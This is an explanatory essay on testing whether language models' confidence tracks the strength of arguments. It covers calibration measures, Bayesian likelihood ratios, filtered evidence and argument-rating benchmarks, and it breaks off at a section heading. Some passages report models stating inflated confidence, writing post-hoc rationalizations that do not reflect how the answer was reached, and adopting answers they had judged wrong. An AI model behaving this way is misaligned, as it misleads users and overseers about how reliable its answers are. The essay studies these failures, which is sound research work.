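# Testing whether a language model's confidence follows the strength of its arguments

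## Answers, reasoning and confidence in language models

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and adds one of them to the text. When asked a question, a modern model can produce an answer, the reasoning text that leads up to it (also known as chain of thought), and, if the user asks, a confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is right. These three need not agree, though readers tend to assume they do because they usually agree in a careful human's writing. A model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion and attach "95%" to it, so one has to test whether its confidence follows the strength of its argument.

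If a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 15 pens, the number that stay sold is 12 × 8 − 15 = 96 − 15 = 81. A model might write exactly that and report 95% confidence. It might also write both steps correctly but answer 83, make two errors that cancel and still answer 81, or get everything right and report 60% confidence.

A language model can get every step of its reasoning right and still give the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave five models chains of true-or-false operations, with a table for looking up each result. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave the wrong answer 31 times out of 450, and in all 31 cases every step was correct. In a second batch of 34 errors, the last step always came to "True" but the declared answer was "False". When the researchers showed the same model the first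 31 chains in new conversations and asked what value the last step had reached, it answered correctly every time.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found the same mismatch in three newer families of models under adversarial pressure over several turns. When the reasoning reached the right option but the model gave a wrong one, the token probabilities just before the answer still favoured the right letter in 84% of cases. The opposite mismatch, a bad argument followed by a correct answer, is harder to notice because checking the answer doesn't reveal it. It can come from post-hoc rationalization, in which the reasoning text justifies an answer reached on other grounds.

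### Three ways to measure confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence. They fall into three families: asking the model how confident it is, reading its token probabilities, and repeating the question to count how often the answers agree.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. A typical prompt, such as the one in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model the question and its own answer and requests a score from 0 to 100. This works through any chat window. But the score is generated text and shares the habits of text, such as a preference for round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one task, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, as people's guesses tend to be. The share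 was 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The score also depends on whose answer the model appears to be rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) placed the same answer once in the model's turn and once in the user's, and found that chat models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own.

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. If a model splits 81 into the tokens "8" and "1" and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a common score, set out in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is their geometric mean, the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This score measures how likely the model is to produce that string at that point in the text, which is not quite the same as how likely the string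 is to be true. Once the reasoning contains "96 − 15 = 81", the model is almost certain to give 81 as its answer, whether or not the steps were sound. Michael and colleagues name this bias as a limitation of their comparison, in which token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were often slightly worse calibrated.

The text before an answer affects its token probabilities even when that text contains no reasoning. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five small open models in different contexts. The answers scored .149 on average after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) points out that many companies do not publish token probabilities, which leaves asking the model how confident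 it is or counting how often it repeats an answer.

Counting means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and using the share of samples that agree as the confidence. If seven samples out of ten give 81, the confidence is 0.7. A model with good grounds for an answer should give it consistently, but a model can also repeat a mistake consistently. In an example from *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight samples out of ten gets a confidence of 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to look for agreement across different models, because they often make different errors. This requires even more runs, and it fails when the models make the same error.

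### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy over many questions. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A single answer cannot show whether 90% confidence was appropriate, because it is either right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90%, and it gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 it states 60% and gets 28 right, which is 70%. Its average confidence is 78% and its overall accuracy 76%, so the totals look excellent. Yet the model is ten points too sure in one group and ten points too unsure in the other. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, catches this by averaging the size of the gap over the groups, each weighted by its share of the questions:

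ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here that comes to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10, or ten points.

Good calibration is still a fairly weak guarantee. A model that stated 76% on all of those questions would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can do badly on one measure and fairly well on the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving 87 open mathematical conjectures at 61.7% on average and solved nine of them, about 10%. Its calibration was very poor, but its AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were of some use for deciding which problems to try first.

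Most studies find models overconfident. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Newer models can be overconfident too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated as long as the relevant evidence was not buried. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was off by only 0.1 points.

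Asking whether a model is well calibrated probably makes sense only for a named task. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested specialised models on spotting false or unsupported claims, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model 15%. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On some tasks, stated confidence is nearly uninformative about correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study on guessing an author's age, found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. It could, however, be used quite reliably to identify which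 model had produced it.

### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models' confidence affects what they do next, by giving them the option to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers recorded the token probability of each choice and rescaled it, using separate questions, to fit the model's accuracy. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

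Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. To test whether it was a cause, the researchers turned to Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could edit, and extracted a direction in that activity that separates confident from unconfident trials. Adding the low-confidence direction at full strength made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, while adding the high-confidence direction reduced this to 7.0%. The model then answered nearly three times as many questions, although the change gave it no new knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

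These results are good evidence that the models have something worth calling confidence and that it influences what they do, at least for one-token answers to factual questions. The study included no reasoning models or reasoning text. The results are much weaker evidence that the confidence is well grounded. Stated and token confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence helped to predict abstention even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

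Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, four of which reason before they answer. Each model answered, stated its confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or withdraw it. In 15 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a benchmark, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that a stated confidence of 95% reflects the model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is correct.

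### Five changes to the pen sum

A model's stated confidence doesn't show by itself whether it follows the strength of the model's arguments, so the tests vary the question or the task and examine how the model responds. Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 15 pens, which leaves 81 sold. A tester can ask the model for the best objection to 81. A decent one is that the story doesn't specify whether the returned pens came from these 12 boxes. The tester can also have the model argue for a rival answer, such as 96, on the ground that returned pens still count as sold, and compare that argument with the case for 81. Another test is to ask whether more than 80 pens stay sold and then, in a fresh conversation, whether 80 or fewer do. A model that gives "yes" 90% the first time should give it 10% the second. The tester can also replace the shop with a fruit stall that sells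 14 crates of 6 lemons and takes back 9 lemons, which makes 75 by the same two steps. Changing "15 pens" to "15 boxes" instead makes the story impossible, because customers return more boxes than the shop sold, and the model should point this out.

The lemon problem tests invariance, meaning that the model's verdict should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. The numbers differ from those in the pen problem, but the method is just as sound, so a model that solved the pen problem with 95% confidence should be about as confident here. The two questions about 80 also test invariance, since both concern the same 81 pens. The box problem tests sensitivity, because it changes something relevant and the verdict should change as a result. Objections and rival arguments can test either one, depending on how good they are. A weak argument for 96 should leave the model's confidence in 81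 where it was, while a receipt showing that five of the returned pens came from another shop should lower it sharply.

A model has to pass both kinds of test because it can easily pass either one alone for a bad reason. A program that replies "95%" to everything will pass any invariance test of its confidence. A model that drops its answer whenever anything changes will catch the 15 boxes, but it will also abandon the answer 81 because the pens have become pencils. Confidence "tracks" an argument if it changes with the argument's strength and otherwise stays the same.

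When Kim and Kang supplied their models with two accepted forms of the same correct answer, stated confidence differed by .114 on average, although it should have been the same. The gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one should have been large, but was only .056. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces part of models' overconfidence to particular word sequences in the reasoning text. Blocking those sequences improved calibration more than letting the model reason normally.

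The clearest sensitivity result comes from Michael and colleagues, who had models guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess would be correct to within a given number of years. Widening the margin from 1 year to 20 raised the true probability from 9.6% to 92.0%. Stated confidence rose a little over half as much, from 34.2% to 80.5%. Stated and true probability correlated much more strongly for the five reasoning models in the study (0.94) than for the others (0.48), though in this task the models could see the difficulty in the question itself.

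## What it means for confidence to follow argument strength

In the age-at-death task, the researchers knew how likely each guess was to be right, so they could see that stated confidence rose too little. An argument has no known probability of this kind, so we have to define strength before we can test whether a model's confidence follows it. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new information, offers a way to define it.

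The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. For a conclusion H and an argument A,

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

where P(H | A) means the probability of H given A. The new odds are the old odds times the last factor, the likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable the argument would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false, and it is what "argument strength" means here. A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should change nothing.

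Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, gives the example of a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Heads is twice as probable from the first kind of coin, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that the coin favors heads.

The same calculation works for the pen sum if we guess some numbers. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that 81 pens stay sold, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then sees a receipt showing that five of the returned pens came from another shop. If such a receipt turns up in 2% of cases where 81 is right, because of muddled paperwork, and in 40% of cases where it is wrong, the ratio is 0.05. The odds fall from 19 to 0.95 and the confidence to about 49%. The argument that returned pens still count as sold, so that the answer is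 96, has a ratio close to 1, because anyone could come up with it about equally easily whichever number is right.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give an exact definition of tracking. If c is the model's confidence in H before it sees the argument and c′ its confidence afterwards, the confidence tracks the argument's strength when

log [c′ / (1 − c′)] − log [c / (1 − c)] = log [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

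The right-hand side is zero in an invariance test and nonzero in a sensitivity test. Its probabilities are a well-informed reader's, not the model's. The left-hand side uses log odds because changes in percentage points are misleading. A ratio of 4 raises a confidence of 50% to 80%, but raises 90% only to 97%.

The strengths of successive arguments add up on this scale. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses such a sum to keep a running estimate of whether a model's reasoning is reliable. But each ratio must be calculated given the earlier arguments, so five paraphrases of an argument together count about as much as the argument stated once.

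Few models will satisfy the equation exactly, but we can measure how close they come. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models short texts about topics such as favourite novelists. They measured, for example, how much a stated preference for "social observers" raised the log odds that the model would name Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this change with the log likelihood ratio, calculated from the probabilities the same model gave that preference after each name. Over 6,460 comparisons per model, the two correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74, and larger models generally did better. But the slope was only 0.30 to 0.48, where Bayes' rule requires 1, so the models updated less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the evidence phrases were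 much less probable than the names. They also tested only models without chat training, of up to about 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

*BASIL* (2025) makes a similar comparison using probabilities that models state when asked. Both methods check a model against its own assessment of the evidence, so they test coherence, which is a weaker requirement than tracking the actual strength of arguments. A model that treated horoscopes as strong evidence and updated on them accordingly would get a perfect score.

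### Accuracy, calibration and persuasiveness

A model can follow the evidence perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the coin is the heads-heavy one but ten flips give seven tails and three heads, which happens about one time in sixty. The four extra tails give a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of the tails-heavy coin, so a model that starts at 50% and updates without error will be 94% confident that the coin is tails-heavy. By contrast, a model that had memorised the answer key would be right every time without using any of the arguments.

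A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't follow argument strength, since it stays at 70% even after a proof or a refutation. A model can also be badly calibrated and still respond correctly to arguments. Suppose a model starts at 95% on questions that it gets right half the time, and an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves it to 98.7%. The two figures should be 50% and 80%, but the model correctly multiplied its odds by 4. A tester could repair this model by correcting its starting point, but no such correction would make the first model's confidence respond to arguments.

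Persuasiveness is harder to separate from strength, because good arguments tend to persuade, and among people fluency is some evidence of truth. Suppose people can support a claim with a well-organised page 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The page then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so readers are right to become more confident in the claim. If a language model can write the same page equally well whether the claim is true or false, the page persuades just as many readers, but its ratio is 1, so it is no evidence that the claim is true.

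### Arguments written to order

The strength of an argument depends on how it was produced as well as on its content. Suppose a user tells a model to defend claim A, and the model produces a good-looking case 90% of the time when A is true and 80% of the time when A is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a reader who starts at 50% confidence in A should move only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the model could produce such a case for a false claim only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4.5 and the reader should move to 82%. The text could be identical in both situations, so the reader can't tell which one applies by reading it more closely. To find out, one would have to make the model defend many claims whose truth is already known and count how often it produces a good-looking case for the false ones.

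Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but chooses which ones to make. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds have more often than empty ones. If listeners treated every such fact as though they had come across it by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could make them believe anything. Yudkowsky says listeners should instead update on the fact that an arguer who selects facts this way chose to mention the stamp.

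The coin shows how much this matters. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability of the heads-heavy coin could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give very different results:

| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the heads-heavy coin |
|---|---|---|
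| Decided on flips 4, 6 and 9 before flipping | 8 | 89% |
| Picked three heads at random, and would have kept quiet if there were fewer | 1.4 | 59% |
| Listed every head | 1/16 | 6% |

A model that argues for a conclusion on request is probably most like the speaker who picks three heads. The same discount applies to reasoning text that is a post-hoc rationalization, because even though nobody requested the argument, the model might have written an equally good one for a different answer.

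An argument written to support an assigned conclusion can count against that conclusion. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called "g" suggests imagining the case an equally able arguer would make if the evidence were evenly balanced. Confidence should rise if the actual case is better than the imagined one and fall if it is worse. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar conclusion using a statistical model in which each argument is a data point that someone may have withheld. Yudkowsky adds in the comments that confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when he stops, because no more are coming. A prompt that asks a model for exactly three reasons removes this clue, since the model will stop at three whether or not it has more.

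A reader still can't dismiss an argument just because someone selected it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence, because selected evidence is still evidence. If a model defends a drug by citing a clinical trial, and the reader confirms that the trial exists, the trial is some evidence for the drug, though the reader has to allow for any trials the model left out.

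### Conservation of expected evidence

A model's failure to make a good case is also evidence. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the model fails 10% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when A is false. A failure should therefore lower an even prior by 17 points, to 33%, while a good case should raise it by 3. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these changes cancel out. Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in his essay of that name. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, which has the same title, lists its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

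The derivation takes two lines. Let E be the event that the model makes a good case. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

= P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The second line averages the two confidences the reader might end up with, weighting each by how likely it is. That average must equal the reader's current confidence. In the example, the model makes a good case 85% of the time overall, so the average is 0.85 × 0.529 + 0.15 × 0.333 = 0.50.

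Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with an account of witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee wrote in 1631. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Both cannot be evidence of guilt, because if one raises the probability of guilt, the other has to lower it. A model makes the same mistake if arguing for A raises its confidence in A no matter how good or bad the argument turns out to be. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures a related fault, the extent to which a model's prior belief alone predicts how its belief will change.

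The rule applies to a fixed claim. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the reader starts out 50% sure of A and ends up 82% sure of it after a good case, or 89% sure that it is false after a poor one. The reader's average confidence in A is still 50%, but their average confidence in whichever side now looks better has risen to 85%. So a model's confidence in "my answer" can legitimately rise with more evidence if the model is free to change the answer.

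The rule also averages over cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two hypotheses start with a probability of 0.50 each. Confidence in one of them should rise to 0.60 on average if it is true, and fall by the same amount on average if its rival is true. If a tester uses only true claims, a good model's confidence should therefore rise on average.

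### Testing models against confirmation theory

Confirmation theory is the branch of philosophy that studies when evidence supports a hypothesis. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) took four assumptions from it and tested whether language models satisfy them. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged, and stronger evidence should raise it more than weaker evidence does. These conditions concern only the direction and relative size of changes in confidence, so testing them doesn't require calculating a likelihood ratio.

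GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two models that are now long out of date, answered science questions, trivia questions and arithmetic word problems. They answered with no evidence, with the original explanation from the dataset, and with altered versions of it. The researchers replaced every sentence with a false one, removed about half the sentences, or added false versions of half the sentences to the original. They also substituted the explanation for a different question, or a text that reached the right answer by a guess or by bad reasoning. They measured confidence by asking for it, from token probabilities and by repeated sampling, and ran Gemini 1.5 Flash as an additional check. The stated confidence on the science questions, with accuracy in brackets, was:

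| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .851 (.670) | .925 (.730) | .930 (.650) |
| Original explanation | .943 (.841) | .986 (.915) | .983 (.860) |
| About half of it | .928 (.770) | .948 (.820) | .936 (.790) |
| Original plus false sentences | .945 (.847) | .977 (.905) | .960 (.870) |
| False sentences only | .827 (.572) | .875 (.675) | .771 (.620) |
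| Explanation for another question | .714 (.530) | .861 (.700) | .554 (.660) |
| Right answer for bad reasons | .835 (.854) | .902 (.880) | .851 (.885) |

The models did best with supporting evidence. The original explanation raised the two GPT models' confidence on all three sets of questions and by all three measures. The one exception was Gemini on trivia, where stated confidence fell from .909 to .881 even though accuracy rose.

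Irrelevant evidence, which should have had no effect, lowered the stated confidence of the GPT models in five of six comparisons. Gemini's fell from .930 to .554 on the science questions while its accuracy stayed almost the same. The prompt's wording may explain some of this, because it asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence". A model that followed this wording literally would report a low number when the passage had nothing to do with the question. The prompt didn't request a number when confidence was measured from token probabilities, and by that measure Gemini's fell only from .900 to .864. But the GPT models' token probabilities fell on every set of questions, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation. Passages from a completely different dataset affected the GPT models less than passages about another question in the same field.

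The result for contrary evidence is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. When GPT-3.5-turbo received false working for the arithmetic problems, its stated confidence rose from .740 to .931 while its accuracy fell from .078 to .023. If the model had switched to the answer that the false working led to, and had reason to trust that working, its confidence should have risen. A fair test of disconfirmation would have measured confidence in the same answer before and after the model saw the working. GPT-4o's stated confidence, by contrast, fell by about four or five points on all three sets.

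To test the effect of evidence strength, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of passages that both contained the right answer. For example, one passage might cite a reputable source and the other an anonymous post, or one might describe a controlled experiment and the other what a witness saw. Stated confidence was significantly higher with the stronger passage (p = .015), as was confidence from sampling (p = .038), but token probability was not (p = .758). Gemini's stated confidence was .981 with a reputable source and .822 with an anonymous one, although its accuracy was nearly the same (.865 and .855). It was more confident but less accurate with detailed passages than with general ones.

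This is some evidence of tracking, because a reader who can't check a claim should trust a reputable source more. But GPT-4o made up the sources, so the models had only the wording to go on. The experiment can't distinguish a model that weighs the reliability of a source from one that has learned to sound more confident after authoritative language. The statistical evidence is also weak, because each significance test in the comparisons with no evidence used just six averages, from two models and three sets of questions.

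In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured something closer to the equation for tracking. In more than ten million trials, they showed twelve models messages that proposed an answer, such as a calculator's output. In their account, a model's final log odds are its initial log odds times a weight, plus a push from the message. Bayes' rule sets the weight at 1, but they found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic. With a weight of 0.4, a model that is 90% sure that 4 × 28 + 15 is 127 rather than 137 would drop to 71% after a message with no push. This could explain why irrelevant passages lower confidence, though the messages in these trials proposed an answer, which an irrelevant passage doesn't do.

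### Objections to the definition

Likelihood ratios don't apply naturally to proofs. A false conclusion can't have a valid proof, so the probability of a valid proof given a false conclusion is zero and the ratio is infinite. It is also unclear how to assign a probability to an argument supposing that 12 × 8 − 15 is not 81, because that is impossible. One solution is to treat the result of a reader's check as the evidence. If a purported proof passes a line-by-line check 95% of the time when its conclusion is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 9.5, and passing the check raises a 50% prior to about 90%.

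This works, but the ratio now depends on both the proof and the checker, so a more careful checker makes the same proof stronger evidence. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* raises what may be a deeper problem, a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment of selected arguments, and connects it to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic already settles. For mathematics, it seems safest to use the definition only to decide whether confidence should rise, fall or stay the same. Confidence should fall when someone breaks a step of the proof and stay the same when someone renames the variables.

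Another objection is that a model's confidence may come from background knowledge rather than the argument. If a model is already 99.9% sure that Paris is the capital of France, an argument with a ratio of 1/4 should lower its confidence only to 99.6%, and a tester who sees "99%" both times might conclude that the argument had no effect. A correct argument that the model could have produced itself may add no new information, so its ratio given the model's background knowledge is close to 1. The definition allows for this because strength is relative to background knowledge, but the tester has to find out what that background is. One way is to ask the question without the argument in a separate conversation. It also helps to choose questions on which the model is unsure, or to use invented facts that it can't have seen.

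A model that knows an answer is wrong may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis tested separately whether models could judge a proposed answer and whether they would adopt it. On problems that asked for true-or-false values satisfying a set of rules, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Prior knowledge can therefore justify leaving confidence unchanged, but it can't justify replacing a correct answer with one the model knows is wrong.

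Experts disagree about how strong an argument is, often because they start with different background knowledge. This makes exact scores doubtful for most real arguments, but a model can still be tested against the range of expert estimates. If experts put the likelihood ratio anywhere from 2 to 10, a model that starts at 50% should end between 67% and 91%. A model that moves only to 52%, or jumps to 99%, is wrong by every expert's estimate.

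Asking a model for the likelihood ratio is not a good substitute for expert judgement. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when models gave a log likelihood ratio directly, the values were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for an outcome counted against it. Having models score the evidence separately under each outcome, from 0 to 10, worked better. If those scores are still too unreliable, a tester can use coins, urns and similar set-ups, where the tester sets the likelihood ratio and so knows it.

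## Whether models can tell strong arguments from weak ones

A model's confidence can follow the strength of an argument only if the model can tell strong arguments from weak ones. This is easy to check with problems about coins and urns, where the likelihood ratio can be calculated. But nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an argument for utilitarianism, and the experts who might estimate it disagree about utilitarianism itself. Researchers instead ask people to compare arguments in pairs, or have experts score them against a written rubric. In medicine, they can use the grades that official bodies give to evidence.

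### Comparing arguments in pairs

People usually find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to give one argument a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each argument i a positive number γ_i, chosen so that the probability of a judge preferring argument i to argument j is

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Suppose 15 people compare three arguments for a lower speed limit. A relies on accident figures, B on the next town having lowered its limit, and C on slow traffic being pleasant. Ten people prefer A to B, 10 prefer B to C, and 12 prefer A to C. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 10/15, 2/(2 + 1) = 10/15 and 4/(4 + 1) = 12/15. The first two results are enough to calculate the scores and predict the third, so researchers can rank hundreds of arguments without comparing every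 pair.

Scores of 4 and 1 mean that judges prefer A to C four times out of five. They aren't likelihood ratios, so both arguments might be nearly worthless. If fluent writing easily impresses the judges, fluent arguments will get higher scores.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested whether models could reproduce a human ranking of this kind. They used 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, for which crowdworkers had made 13,952 comparisons. The crowdworkers judged logical quality (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to settle the disagreement). Only logical quality is close to argument strength as defined here.

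Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the same pairs by answering "A", "B" or "Tie". The researchers counted each tie as one win for each side. Llama-70B agreed most with the crowdworkers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between its ranking and theirs was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the correlation measure. Randomness in the models' answers explains little of the disagreement with the crowdworkers, because repeated runs gave different labels in fewer than 8% of cases.

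It's hard to say how good a kappa of 0.493 is, because only one crowdworker judged each pair. If two crowdworkers would have agreed no better than that, the model did about as well as a person could.

### Expert ratings of objections

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, relied on experts instead of crowdworkers. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs texts that take a position with objections to them, on topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The researchers call these questions conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but that arguments still help. They assume that people who disagree about a conclusion can agree about the quality of an objection. For example, a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could both accept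 that a problem with infinite utilities hardly matters to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

The raters give every objection seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection says is true |
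| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the objection is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the fraction by which the objection should cut the confidence of a reader who had found the position compelling. In an example from the rubric, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. An objection to X alone has a centrality of 1/3, because without X the chance of Z drops from 75% to 50%. If the objection only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5, so the chance of Z should drop by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

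This is close to the definition of argument strength as a likelihood ratio, but converting a score into a ratio requires knowing the reader's initial confidence. For example, a product of 0.5 halves the reader's confidence. Going from 95% to 47.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1/21, while going from 60% to 30% takes 1/3.5.

Several of the rubric's rules stop an objection from scoring well just because it sounds good. Appealing to authority or asserting the conclusion more confidently adds nothing to an objection's strength. A generic complaint that the position fails to justify its claims should usually score zero, and impressive-sounding filler counts as dead weight.

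One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another objection is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. The two objections begin almost identically, and a reader has to follow the logic to see which one works. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad objection 0.9 and called it "devastating".

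### Scores on LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA has since grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 objections and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Because the experts' ratings contain some noise, even a model with the best possible judgement would probably score only about 85.

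Correlation is unaffected by some faults that matter little here, such as rating every objection 0.2 too high, but other measures penalise them heavily. The average overall rating in the September 2025 version of LMCA was a little over 0.3, and a program that gave every objection this average would have had a lower mean squared error than all but a few frontier models.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, published in August 2026, combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other tests weighted at 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another, and DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. If the best possible score is about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the others, the highest possible index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

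Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Perfect results on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute only 40 points, so its LMCA score must be at least about 56. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027.

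A correlation well above zero means that current models can detect argument strength to a useful degree, at least when they are told what to look for. They may still be doing so without following the argument.

### Whether a trained judge learned style or substance

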